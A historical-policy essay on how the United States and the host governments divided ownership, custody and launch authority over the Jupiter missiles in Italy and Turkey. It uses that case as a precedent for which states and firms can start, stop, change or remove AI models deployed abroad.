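# The Jupiter Missiles in Italy and Turkey as a Precedent for Host-State Control of AI Systems Deployed Abroad

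## What were the Jupiter missiles, and what does it mean to deploy an AI system abroad?

The Jupiter was an American ballistic missile with a nuclear warhead. Between 1960 and 1963 the United States kept 45 of them in two allied countries, 30 in southern Italy and 15 in western Turkey, under agreements that divided control between Washington and each host government. Italy and Turkey were the host states, and the United States was the supplier state, meaning the country the weapon came from and whose law bound its maker.

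Hospitals and ministries in one country now rely on AI models trained by companies in another, and both governments may want a say in what the models do and whether they keep running. The Jupiter agreements are an example of states dividing this kind of control over a dangerous machine. How far the example applies to AI depends on the details of both technologies, starting with what they are.

### The missile

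Wernher von Braun's team at the Army Ballistic Missile Agency in Alabama designed the Jupiter, and Chrysler built it. The Air Force had a rival missile, the Thor, and did not want the Jupiter, but operated it because the Defense Department had barred the Army from long-range missiles in 1956. The Jupiter stood 60 feet tall and had a range of about 1,500 miles. Its warhead had a yield of about 1.4 megatons, nearly a hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It could reach Moscow from either host country in about 15 minutes.

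The Jupiter's engine burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which boils away at ordinary temperatures, so crews stored the missile empty. It stood upright on an open pad, with only its bottom third enclosed by metal panels that sheltered the men servicing it. When ordered to fire, crews had to pump in about 68,000 pounds of oxygen and 30,000 pounds of kerosene, align the guidance system and load the target. That took about 15 minutes, after which an officer and two crewmen in a trailer could launch the missile. The Army had intended to move the Jupiter around by road so that it would be hard to find, but in November 1958 the Air Force decided to put it on fixed sites, with three missiles per site and five sites per squadron.

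The Jupiters stood in the open at known sites and needed fifteen minutes' notice to launch, so they were easy to destroy on the ground. In February 1961, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons law and agreements with allies for the US Congress, called them obsolete in a report quoted in *Strategic nuclear missiles in Turkey* (Criss, 1997). The committee expected a Soviet surprise attack to eliminate the missiles at once and advised against even starting construction at the five Turkish sites. A weapon that cannot survive an attack is mainly useful to the side that shoots first, and *Turkish–American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1957–63* (Seydi, 2010) concludes that the Jupiters would have provoked an attack rather than deterred one. But in the winter of 1962–63, General Lauris Norstad, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR, the American who heads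 NATO's military command there), still opposed withdrawing them, partly because of the targets they covered and partly for their psychological effect.

They were also hazardous to live near. Lightning struck Jupiters in Italy four times between October 1961 and August 1962. Two of the strikes released gas into the core of the warhead and partly armed it. The Air Force put up towers to divert the lightning only after the fourth strike.

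### The offer, and why most allies declined

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead across the Atlantic. Many Americans wrongly concluded that their country had fallen behind in missiles. The allies worried more specifically about whether Washington would still risk its own cities to defend theirs. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, follows the historian Philip Nash in treating the missiles deployed in Europe as a way to restore the allies' confidence in the American guarantee.

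NATO's heads of government met in Paris that December and decided to stockpile nuclear warheads in Europe and to put intermediate-range missiles at the disposal of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR). NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1957) records both decisions and states that deployment would proceed "in agreement with the states directly concerned". Every ally therefore approved the missiles without being obliged to host any.

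Most allied governments did not agree to host the missiles. According to Seydi, some were afraid of antagonising the Soviet Union and others feared opposition at home. Britain accepted 60 Thors. The Pentagon had tentatively assigned the first three Jupiter squadrons, all 45 missiles, to France, but Charles de Gaulle came to power in June 1958 and refused them. Greece hesitated and never took any. That left Italy and Turkey. Turkey had not been anybody's first choice, since both Norstad and some State Department officials expected a missile base so close to the Soviet border to bring a strong reaction from Moscow.

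President Eisenhower also had doubts. In June 1959, he wondered whether the West was being unduly provocative, according to the record of a White House meeting that Criss recounts. Douglas Dillon of the State Department replied that it would be very serious to back down now, apparently under threat from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and that treating Turkey differently from other allies would cause great difficulty. By then, these concerns made the offer hard to withdraw, regardless of what the missiles were worth.

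### What Italy and Turkey wanted

Italy wanted the missiles mainly for the status they would bring. *Italy's Nuclear Choices* (Nuti 2011) describes a governing class preoccupied with parity among the European powers. It expected the countries with access to nuclear weapons to make the alliance's crucial decisions, and saw close cooperation with NATO and the United States as its only way into that group. In a telegram of October 1962, summarised in Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the US ambassador in Rome wrote that the missiles were valuable to Italy because they drew attention to its position in the alliance. Italy also wanted Italian contractors to build the sites and Italian firms to make some of the components.

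Turkey's reasons were more mixed. The prime minister, Adnan Menderes, and his foreign minister, Fatin Rüştü Zorlu, wanted standing in NATO. They also regarded the missiles as the best deterrent available after a revolution in neighbouring Iraq had left them feeling encircled. Turkey needed money too. It was running an annual payments deficit of about $350 million, and $234 million of the $359 million in foreign aid it received in 1958 came from the United States. Criss thinks it plausible that aid helped decide the matter, because the United States would find it awkward to let Turkey fail financially after spending $100 million on a squadron and while keeping warheads there. Seydi ranks aid as the most important motive. Criss was writing before Turkey had opened its official papers, so this part of the case rests on circumstantial evidence, though that evidence is suggestive.

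The Turkish government wanted a visible sign of the American commitment. The best evidence is how it compared the Jupiter with the alternative, the Polaris missile, which was carried by submarines and far harder to destroy. Seydi reports that Turkish officials told the Americans more than once that missiles on Turkish soil were firm proof of the commitment and that submarines cruising the Mediterranean were not. Some Turkish officers thought this preference was a mistake. Admiral Sezai Orkunt, who had served in the defence attaché's office in Washington, told Criss that he and his colleagues sent home numerous reports on the missiles' liabilities. When he later became director of intelligence, he looked for the reports in the archives and could not find any.

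A government that wants a weapon mostly for its presence has less reason to bargain over how it is used. This seems to have been true of Turkey at least. On 10 September 1959, the American embassy received authority to open negotiations. Within five days it reported that the Turks had accepted the American draft, apparently without change, according to Herter's *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower* (1959).

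### Dates

| | Italy | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between governments | 26 March 1959 | Notes of 18 September and 28 October 1959 |
| Technical agreement | August 1959 | May or June 1960 |
| Missiles | 30, at ten sites around Gioia del Colle | 15, at five sites near Izmir |
| Operational | In stages, 1960 to 1961 | 6 November 1961 to 5 March 1962 |
| Dismantling | From early April 1963 | 15 to 24 April 1963 |

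The fall of the government in Rome delayed the Italian agreement. The papers had been ready for a couple of weeks when Amintore Fanfani resigned as prime minister in January 1959, and an Italian official told the Americans that a caretaker cabinet was unlikely to feel entitled to sign such an important agreement. Merchant's *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs* (1959) advised waiting, since visible American pressure might give someone a pretext to bring down the next government too. After signing, Italy caused further delay by insisting on a second, more detailed agreement between the two air forces. Grimwood and Strowd's *History of the Jupiter Missile System* (1962) attributes the delay to arguments over funding and over the share of work for Italian companies.

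Sources disagree on the date of the Turkish agreement. The published exchange, *Introduction of Modern Weapons into NATO Defense Forces* (1959), consists of an American note of 18 September and a Turkish reply of 28 October, and it took effect on the date of the reply. According to an editor's footnote to Herter's memorandum, the agreement was signed without publicity on 20 September. Seydi gives 25 October. Grimwood and Strowd give 28 October in one chapter and 23 October in another. The dates may differ partly because there was more than one document. The published notes never mention the Jupiter. They refer to "modern weapons, including atomic weapons" and propose that the two governments agree on the details. Both governments kept the papers containing those details secret, so Turkish citizens could not learn from the public text who could fire which weapons.

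A smaller disagreement concerns when the Turkish missiles became operational. Morgan dates the first operational site to March 1962, whereas Criss dates the first launch position to 6 November 1961 and the last to 5 March 1962. Criss's dates fit better with a caption from the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, according to which the whole squadron of 15 missiles was operational in March. By either account, the full squadron was in place for little more than thirteen months. The United States removed it as part of the secret bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 April 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy in a note quoted by the National Security Archive that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday".

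### What an AI system consists of

Apart from its warhead and fuel trucks, a missile is a single object in one place. A large AI model in use has several parts, which companies in different countries can own.

The model itself is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The company that trains the model, called the developer, usually owns the weights. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, but the finished model is easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place.

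Weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto chips. Running a trained model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. For large models, this requires specialised processors, usually several working together because one cannot hold all the weights in its memory. The chips sit in a data centre, which supplies electricity, cooling and network connections. Unlike the weights and chips, the data centre cannot be moved. It is subject to the courts and police of the state where it stands, and it depends on that state's power grid.

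Serving software sits between the user and the weights. It checks who is asking, adds the developer's standing instructions to the request, passes everything to the model, screens the answer and keeps a log. If the model works as an agent, this software also connects it to email, databases or machinery. The software determines much of what users take to be the model's character, and an operator can alter that in minutes without changing the weights.

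Developers also update deployed systems by replacing the weights with newer versions, repairing the software and adjusting the filters as people find ways around them. A model that stops receiving updates keeps running, but nobody fixes its known faults, and it falls behind newer models.

### Three ways for a system to be abroad

Suppose a hospital in Turin uses a model from an American developer.

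In the simplest arrangement, an Italian hospital sends requests over a network to a model in a Virginia data centre, which sends back answers. No part of the system is in Italy, so strictly speaking Italy is only the customer's country, not a host state. The Italian government can forbid the hospital to use the service or block the traffic. The developer can close the hospital's account, and the American government can order the developer to do so.

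The developer might instead run the model in a data centre outside Milan, perhaps because Italian law requires patient records to stay in the country or because the answers arrive faster. The weights and chips are then on Italian soil, where a judge can issue an order against the operator and the authorities can cut the power. But the developer's engineers may be in California with the administrative passwords, able to stop, change or erase the model from there. Often a cloud provider owns the chips and rents them to the developer, so both governments have another firm to deal with.

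Alternatively, Italy could have its own copy of the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and others could license them to a particular customer. The hospital, or the Italian state on its behalf, loads the copy onto machines it controls and runs it with its own staff. Whoever runs the copy can retrain it or remove its filters. The developer can refuse to supply the next version and can sue under the licence, if there is one. But unless the developer has built in a technical means of control, it cannot switch the copy off, and it cannot be sure of getting it back.

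People would describe all three as an American AI system in use in Italy, but you can tell very little from that phrase about who controls the system. The same was true of an American missile in Turkey. It is more useful to ask who holds each of four separate powers. The first is the power to start the machine, by launching the missile or putting the model to work. The second is the power to stop it or prevent a particular use. The third is the power to change it, by giving the missile a new target or the model new weights and instructions. The fourth is the power to remove it, with or without the other party's consent.

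## Who owned, operated and could fire a Jupiter?

On paper, the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey belonged to the host states, whose air forces were to operate them. The United States owned the warheads, and American officers guarded them. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe planned how to use the missiles, but he could order a launch only if the United States and the host government both consented. This division came mostly from an American law that barred the United States from giving nuclear weapons to anyone else, including allies.

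### What American law allowed

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made it unlawful, with narrow exceptions, for any person to transfer or possess an atomic weapon. Ramey, who directed the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), pointed out in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the Act counted foreign governments as persons. An American official who gave Italy a warhead would therefore have broken the law, and so would Italy by taking it.

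The Act's definition of an atomic weapon, however, excluded whatever carried the weapon, so long as the carrier was a "separable and divisible part" of it. A Jupiter without its warhead was therefore legally only a vehicle. According to the US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), this definition left the department free to treat a missile and its warhead as two things, and to transfer ownership of one without the other.

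Congress loosened the restrictions further in 1958, after Sputnik and the Paris meeting. The president could now transfer non-nuclear parts of weapons systems to allies and give their forces the classified information they needed for training. But the Joint Committee limited detailed cooperation on weapons to Britain. It also doubled the waiting period in Congress for agreements with allies, from 30 days to 60, during which the two Houses could block an agreement by passing a resolution.

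The United States signed an agreement of this kind with Italy in December 1960. Its text is in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation with Italy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (1961), the record of a public hearing. The agreement covers training, defence planning and non-nuclear parts of weapons systems, and it bars the transfer of atomic weapons, their parts or nuclear material. A State Department official told the committee that it was "practically identical" to the agreements with Turkey, Greece, West Germany and the Netherlands.

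At the hearing, Senator George Aiken asked what would happen if the government in Rome changed. He was told that the president could stop further transfers at any time. But General Herbert Loper of the Defense Department conceded that he saw no way to recover equipment the United States had already sold or information it had already shared. The warhead was therefore the only component through which the United States could keep some control over a missile it had transferred.

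These agreements did not set the terms for the Jupiters, though. John Graham of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the warheads, told the same hearing that the Italian agreement did not cover the deployment of atomic weapons. Washington and Rome had concluded their missile agreement in March 1959, almost two years before the cooperation agreement reached Congress. The first Italian launch position was due to be ready on 1 April 1960, according to the *History* of the Jupiter programme. A subcommittee of the Joint Committee toured NATO bases late that year. It complained in its report, which the US Department of Defense reproduces in part, that the executive branch thought only fighter-bombers required a cooperation agreement, and then only for the last two weeks of training. Congress therefore had its sixty days to examine a general promise of cooperation, while the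 papers that dealt with who could fire a Jupiter did not go through that procedure.

### The Thor agreement

Neither host published those papers. Criss reports that the State Department's reason was that the notes exchanged with Turkey included operational details. Britain published its agreement for the Thor within weeks. The UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958) contains a memorandum of ten short paragraphs, dated 22 February 1958, which is the best available model for the Jupiter terms.

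Under paragraphs 3 and 4, British personnel would operate the missiles after American training, and Britain would own them as soon as it could operate them. Duncan Sandys, the defence minister, told the House of Commons that the United States would supply the missiles at its own expense and that Britain would spend about £10 million, mainly on the sites (Hansard, 1958).

British ownership came with unusual limits. Britain could keep the missiles only in the United Kingdom, at sites both governments had agreed on. Test firings would normally take place on American ranges, and Britain needed American agreement to use the Woomera range in Australia instead. Under paragraph 8 of the agreement, references to missiles do not include warheads, which remain in "full United States ownership, custody and control". Custody here means physically guarding an item, with the power to deny it to others.

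Paragraph 7 makes launching the missiles "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments", taken in light of the circumstances at the time and their obligations under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. The clause commits neither government to agree in advance, so each would still have to decide whether to launch even after a Soviet attack. The agreement was to last at least five years, after which either government could end it on six months' notice.

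Members of Parliament immediately asked what Britain was getting. George Brown, for the Labour opposition, observed that the country would have a good deal less control over these missiles than over its own bombers, and asked whether it would make its own warheads for them and so gain complete control. Sandys replied that Britain had no such plan because it was concentrating on a more advanced rocket of its own. Brown's suggestion was the only way around the arrangement, since a host that could build a warhead could put it on a missile it already owned, and American custody would then matter much less. Neither Italy nor Turkey had its own warheads.

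Sandys also insisted that a launch would need a positive decision by both governments, "not military commanders". He declined to explain how the two governments would consult in the time available.

### How closely the Jupiter terms followed

According to an editor's footnote to Merchant's memorandum, Italy took ownership of its Jupiters under an American aid programme, as Britain did with the Thors. Italian airmen manned both squadrons, and the Italian air force took over the last of the ten launch positions on 20 June 1961, ten days ahead of schedule.

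Third, Italy already had a provision on consent to use for the Jupiters, and it wanted the same provision when it later negotiated a separate agreement with the United States on stockpiling warheads for Italian forces. In a telegram that the National Security Archive has published, the American embassy in Rome told Washington that the missile agreement called for Italian "agreement". The embassy and General Norstad both thought the United States could not legitimately deny the request, but the embassy still hoped to substitute "consultation", which Norstad preferred. A right of agreement lets a government stop a launch by refusing, while a right of consultation only lets it object. Norstad's preference shows that the Americans understood the Jupiter wording as a real concession and did not want to repeat it.

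The State Department was equally reluctant, and instructed the embassy not to propose adding "paragraph 8 in IRBM memorandum" to the stockpile agreement, according to another document from the National Security Archive. (An IRBM is an intermediate-range ballistic missile, such as the Jupiter.) So the Italian terms, like the British ones, were set out in a memorandum with numbered paragraphs, though the numbering probably differed. Paragraph 8 of the Thor memorandum keeps the warheads American, and Washington would have had little reason to resist repeating that. The Italian paragraph 8 is more likely to have been the consent clause.

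Less evidence survives for Turkey. The editors who published Herter's memorandum found no copy of the American draft that the Turks accepted so quickly. But Criss quotes a description of an earlier letter from SACEUR, which the Turkish defence ministry accepted, opening the way to negotiations. The letter differed from the Italian case only in that it did not propose a separate Turkish missile command between SACEUR and the squadron, though it left room for one if Turkey took more missiles. If the Turkish terms were otherwise the same as the Italian ones, Turkey should have had the same right of agreement. This is an inference from a letter about command, but it fits with the speed of the negotiation.

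The United States wanted the first launch position in Turkey ready by June 1961, and Turkish airmen would not be trained in time. According to the *History*, Turkey therefore accepted in the technical agreement of June 1960 that American airmen would man the missiles at first. Under the Thor rule, ownership of a missile passed to the host only when the host could operate it. If Turkey's text had the same rule, the United States would have owned the missiles near Izmir until Turkish crews took over.

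The Jupiter terms also differed from Thor's on command. Britain assigned its Thors to RAF Bomber Command, which coordinated its plans with the American strategic bomber force. Seydi writes that the Jupiters were at SACEUR's disposal in peace and war, so he probably controlled their targeting. Under the general NATO procedure that the US Department of Defense describes, the United States allotted a number of warheads each year to its commander in Europe. SACEUR divided them among a campaign against enemy nuclear forces, attacks on supply and movement, regional battles and a reserve. Regional commanders then drew up plans for their share and sent them to his headquarters for approval. The procedure gave a government no separate vote on the targets of missiles on its soil, even if it owned them.

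SACEUR gave orders to Italian and Turkish units through his NATO post and, as commander of American forces in Europe, also gave orders to the Americans guarding the warheads.

### A launch, step by step

The sequence below draws on several documents. Some cover both missiles, some only the Thor, and some set out NATO's general rules.

1. The warhead is already on the missile. With slower weapons, such as the Honest John artillery rocket, the American custodian kept the warhead in storage in normal times. Once it was on the rocket, he held back an arming plug without which it could not explode. The US Department of Defense exempted both the Thor and the Jupiter from this rule, because removing a vital part and storing it separately would have delayed the launch and might have made the system less safe.

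2. The governments decide. For the Thor, the published text requires a joint decision by London and Washington. For the Jupiter, SACEUR needed authority from Washington to use nuclear weapons, plus the host's consent. The embassy telegram is the evidence for Italian consent, and Seydi's account is the evidence for Turkish consent.

3. The order goes out to two groups of people. Under NATO's general rules, SACEUR ordered the allied unit to act, while the American command in Europe told the custodians to release the weapon. These rules applied to all NATO nuclear weapons, and the Jupiters presumably followed them. Thor crews took their orders from Bomber Command.

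4. The crew prepares the missile. For the Jupiter this took about fifteen minutes. In Italy the crew was Italian. In Turkey it was at first American. The Defense Department maintained that, for both missiles, several events before launch required the knowledge and participation of the American custodians, so they would have known of an unauthorised countdown before its last moment.

5. Two officers turn their keys. Ramey describes a launch controlled by one key in the hands of an American officer and another in the hands of an officer from the country where the base stood. His evidence was a set of press photographs from a Thor base in England, which appeared while the Defense Department still classified the system as secret. He applied the term "2 key" to the Jupiter as well, and the Defense Department referred to a two-key feature of intermediate-range missiles generally. Neither account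 gives the order in which the officers turned the keys or explains what each key did electrically.

After the fifth step nobody had any control left, because a ballistic missile cannot be called back.

Host crews needed training and information as well as a key. In May 1959, fifteen months after the Thor agreement, senior British and American air force officers met at the Pentagon to discuss whether they could call the missiles operational. According to Swihart's record for the State Department, *Operational Status of THORS* (1959), they agreed that the British could launch a Thor only with help from American personnel and the contractors. The RAF lacked up-to-date firing manuals. It wanted to rehearse with dummy warheads but did not know enough about the American plans, and it asked "who literally does what to what" when the time came to handle the real ones. Until the training was complete,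 Britain had a say in the decision to launch but depended on Americans to carry it out.

The American key also had to satisfy both the allied governments, which had agreed to joint control, and the Atomic Energy Act, which required that no foreign government possess the warhead. The Defense Department argued that the two keys gave joint control of the missile system, while the American custodian's overriding control of the launch gave the United States full possession of the warhead. The argument is coherent up to a point, because a person who can always prevent the use of an object has a fair claim to control it, even if someone else can prevent its use too. But possession usually also means that nobody else can take the object, and a launch key did not stop anyone from taking the warhead. The Joint Committee's members came to regard American custody as largely a fiction, and they pressed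 for permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon unusable until someone enters a code held elsewhere.

### What each government could do with its key

A rule or device under which two parties must both act is called a two-key or dual-key arrangement. It has four possible outcomes.

| United States | Host state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | The missile can be fired |
| Agrees | Refuses | No launch |
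| Refuses | Agrees | No launch |
| Refuses | Refuses | No launch |

A launch requires the agreement of both the United States and the host. Each government therefore has a use veto, meaning the power to prevent a particular use. Neither has a right to use the missile, because its own agreement is not enough to launch it.

If the Jupiter text had provided only for consultation, the second row would have been different, because American agreement would have been enough to fire the missile. The host's answer would not have changed the outcome in any row. The United States would have had both a veto and a right to use the missile, and the host would have had neither.

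SACEUR's order was strictly a third condition, since he might have chosen other weapons even if both governments had agreed. But he was an American officer under the president's authority, so his power to refuse gave nobody outside Washington another veto.

The arrangement is much better at preventing launches than at ensuring them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each government would approve an unjustified launch 1% of the time and would approve a justified one in time 90% of the time. If they judge independently, both will approve an unjustified launch only 0.01% of the time, but they will fail to launch 19% of the time when they should. In practice they would probably not judge independently, because they would be looking at much the same radar reports and talking to each other. A false alarm that convinced one might well convince the other, so the protection against unjustified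 launches is weaker than this calculation implies.

Silence also counts as refusal, because a government that is out of contact or has been destroyed cannot turn its key. This was a serious weakness for a missile as exposed as the Jupiter. An ally that wanted the Jupiters to deter an attack had to hope that Moscow would expect both governments to respond.

### Did Turkey have a key?

Historians disagree on whether the table describes Turkey. Seydi writes that SACEUR could decide to launch only with the consent of the American and Turkish governments. Criss writes that Turkish military personnel "would not be operating on a double-key basis", and doubts that Turkey's head of government would have been part of the coordination.

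Neither Seydi nor Criss quotes the agreement. Seydi gives a reference for his statement, while Criss makes hers in passing, without one, as she argues that coordination between so many people might have wasted vital time. Seydi is more likely to be right about what the text required. His account fits with the Italian right of agreement, with SACEUR's letter, which treated the two hosts almost alike, and with what American officials expected. In a memorandum of June 1960, Ramey told the Joint Committee's leaders that the host nations would operate the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy, much as Britain operated its Thors. Turkey had had a military coup less than three weeks earlier, and Ramey was worried enough about a coup or a change of government in a host country to propose that officers from several NATO countries take over the host's part in the two-key arrangement.

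But Ramey was describing a plan, since no Jupiter in Turkey was yet operational. Criss may well be right about what happened at the sites. The two historians are partly answering different questions, since Seydi is writing about governments and Criss about soldiers. While American airmen manned the missiles, there was no Turkish launch crew to hold a second key. The Turkish government could still have had a right to refuse, but its refusal would have had to reach the launch site through SACEUR or the American chain of command.

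Norstad saw a use for such an arrangement before Turkey had signed anything. Some State Department officials opposed giving Turkey the missiles, partly, Criss suggests, because the Menderes government had wanted to march into Iraq after the 1958 revolution there. In February 1959 Norstad told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that if people were worried about the Turks misusing the missiles, the United States could "drag out indefinitely" the arrangements that kept American personnel present. He wanted to show that the United States could prevent a Turkish launch, but a site with only Americans at the controls would also have weakened Turkey's veto. If two American officers had been ordered to fire over Ankara's objection, no Turk in the launch trailer could have withheld a key.

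## How much control did the two keys give each government in practice?

American officials worried much more about whether the United States could stop a launch than about whether the host could. In November and December 1960, five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight NATO countries, from Britain to Turkey. Congressman Chet Holifield, who led the tour, believed afterward that American custody was mostly nominal at many of the sites.

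### What the inspectors found

The committee gave its report to the new Kennedy administration early in 1961. The State Department's Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961) appraised the report for colleagues and described the committee's worry about a "fictional weapons custody system".

NATO's military headquarters defined custody as enough control that nobody could get a weapon without authority except by an act of force. The US Department of Defense notes that nobody specified how much force. The same rules relied on the ally whose unit would fire the weapon to protect it from enemy troops, saboteurs and paramilitaries, so the Americans guarding a warhead worked inside a perimeter that host soldiers defended. If those soldiers had tried to seize the warhead, the few American custodians could not have held out for long. In the department's words, once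 a warhead was on a two-key missile, American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

The committee worried most about weapons on alert. In January 1960 General Norstad, as SACEUR, decided to keep some allied aircraft and missiles ready with complete nuclear weapons already attached. The procedures took effect in July, and the committee learned of them only afterwards. Two years earlier, the Defense Department had told Congress that it would keep the nuclear parts separate from their delivery systems.

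The inspectors thought the missiles at a Jupiter site in Italy were too easy to attack, and proposed shielding and new precautions against sabotage. They opposed the Turkish sites because the Jupiter was obsolete and because they considered Turkey politically unstable, and they suggested giving Polaris missiles to NATO instead.

Communications were poor too. One base, which Holifield did not name, depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. Such lines could fail or be taken over before any fighting began. The committee wanted a private short-wave system. It also wanted separate American and NATO networks, in case political indecision during an emergency led to a change of signals.

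Several of the committee's other proposals were precautions in case the host itself might become a threat. It recommended that at least two American guards accompany every weapon in transit, whatever guards the host provided, and that American units have their own vehicles for evacuating warheads and their own means of destroying them. The committee also found that host crews were getting too little help. In every country it visited, the men who would operate the weapons had received little or none of the secret weapons data, even where the United States had already given it to their government. These crews probably depended on the Americans beside them more than the agreements implied.

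The State Department's appraiser thought that many of the committee's members had found what they hoped to find. The members had certainly been arguing about custody all year, but the State Department had negotiated many of the arrangements and had its own reasons to play down the criticism. Later events mostly support the committee. In March 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told Kennedy that his department had acted to correct deficiencies in security, command, communications and custodial procedures.

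### Six ways to hold the weapons

The committee offered the administration six alternatives, which it wanted considered urgently:

1. The United States could take complete possession and custody.
2. It could go back to guarding the warhead, or its nuclear component, apart from the missile or aircraft.
3. It could carry on with the existing "fictional" custody, in which it shared some possession and control with the host.
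4. It could openly share possession with NATO, as a body distinct from its members, through multinational task forces.
5. It could transfer the weapons, or control over them, to an independent NATO task force.
6. It could transfer the weapons to individual allies, on different terms for different countries.

Separating the warheads from the missiles again would have satisfied the lawyers, but the Jupiter would probably have lost its fifteen-minute readiness. A NATO task force might have replaced Italy's veto with a say as one of fifteen members. Only the sixth alternative would have let a host use a weapon without American agreement.

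None of the six items on the committee's list gave a host a surer way to refuse. The committee was asking how much control the United States should keep, and the host's veto remained on the list mainly as part of an arrangement that the committee considered unlawful or close to it.

Holifield and his colleagues wanted the executive to ask Congress openly for a change in the law if it meant to share possession of the weapons. The Eisenhower administration had resisted this, and in December 1960 the State Department told the committee that legislation on joint possession would limit American freedom of action. The vagueness of the arrangement was useful to the executive, which could tell allies that they shared control and tell Congress that the United States had kept it.

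### Missiles and bombers

General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to succeed Norstad, met the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) in closed session on 18 September. Holifield told him that on the 1960 tour the members had found technical custody but very little real custody. He said that friendly nations had the weapons for practical purposes, and that the American part was "just a token custody". Holifield thought the executive was evading the law, although most members of Congress believed it was complying.

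But Holifield did not think this was equally true of every weapon. He said one could argue that the United States had transferred only the missile if it still held the warhead, but that an allied aircraft waiting on a runway with an American bomb attached was "a little different".

A pilot who took off without orders would have had sole possession of the bomb, whereas a Jupiter crew still needed the American officer's key. In February 1960 Holifield had drawn the line at take-off. He was willing to compare custody of a bomb on a parked aircraft to a soldier guarding a storage bunker, but not after the aircraft had left the ground. Senator Clinton Anderson, then the committee's chairman, was stricter. According to the US Department of Defense, he thought that any American weapon attached to an allied carrier was no longer in exclusive American custody. By that standard, the United States did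 not have exclusive custody of the Jupiter warheads either.

Both men had a point, because they were worried about different dangers. The American key was a reasonable safeguard against a host crew that fired without permission, but a poor one against a host army that took over the site, since soldiers who could overpower the custodian could also take his key. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee had feared such a takeover, "a Colonel's Revolt" in a country with an unstable government. During the tour, the physicist Harold Agnew, a committee consultant, had suggested an electronic device with a master control held by Americans.

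### The lock

The device became the permissive action link (PAL). Kennedy ordered it for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, American as well as allied, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (6 June 1962). An attached memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, explains how it would work.

Longer-range missiles such as the Jupiter, and most aircraft bombs, would get an electromechanical lock released by a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this lock and would instead have a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. For short-range missiles, custodians would keep the plugs in self-destructing safes.

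Any level of command could hold the number needed to arm the weapon. If a distant headquarters held it, nobody at the site could arm the weapon until headquarters sent it. If the American custodian held it, the weapon would be as ready as before but little better controlled.

Wiesner listed four possible purposes for the lock, in order of increasing difficulty: stopping a single deranged individual, satisfying the law on American control, preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis, and keeping a weapon useless to people who had seized it. He thought existing precautions dealt with part of the first problem. The available equipment could not solve the last, because captors with enough time might bypass the lock. That would require a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tampered with it.

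He gave Kennedy five programmes to choose from.

| Programme | Weapons covered | Completed by | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiters, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
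| IV | As III, plus American weapons committed to NATO, except on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | As IV, plus American weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth, and the administration asked Congress for $23.3 million.

This was more than the committee had wanted. Holifield had in mind weapons surrounded by foreign forces, and he saw no need for locks on American ships, where they might only cause delay. Lemnitzer agreed. He accepted locks in some places but expected communications to be unreliable in a nuclear war. If a Soviet strike destroyed the headquarters that held the code, American forces might be unable to use their own weapons. He warned that the United States could in effect disarm itself by hurrying the device into service.

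Other officials worried about American commanders as well as allies. In July 1961 a paper from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, alarmed lawyers at the State Department. They wrote in the department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) that the paper gave the impression that units in the field would fire when they believed they were under attack, without waiting for the president. If that was the fear, it made sense to lock American weapons too. Locking both American and allied weapons also had a diplomatic advantage, since locking only allied weapons would have made it plain to the allies that Washington did not trust them.

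### Did a Jupiter ever have one?

At a meeting with the committee on 1 May 1962, Gilpatric said Kennedy had given top priority to locks for the Jupiters. According to the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, thought work on the locks could start that summer and finish by the end of the year or by the following autumn. In his memorandum four weeks later, Wiesner gave June 1963 as the date for the smallest programme, which covered the Jupiters.

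Kennedy had just approved about 1,000 more warheads for allied forces, and Gilpatric confirmed that the United States would deploy them before the locks were ready. On 22 March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the whole lock programme top national priority. Crews in Italy began dismantling their Jupiters within about two weeks, and the last one in Turkey was down by 24 April.

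It is therefore very unlikely that any Jupiter in Europe carried a working lock. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Washington told the American custodians to wreck the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without authority. That would have been a strange precaution if the missiles already needed a code from headquarters to fire.

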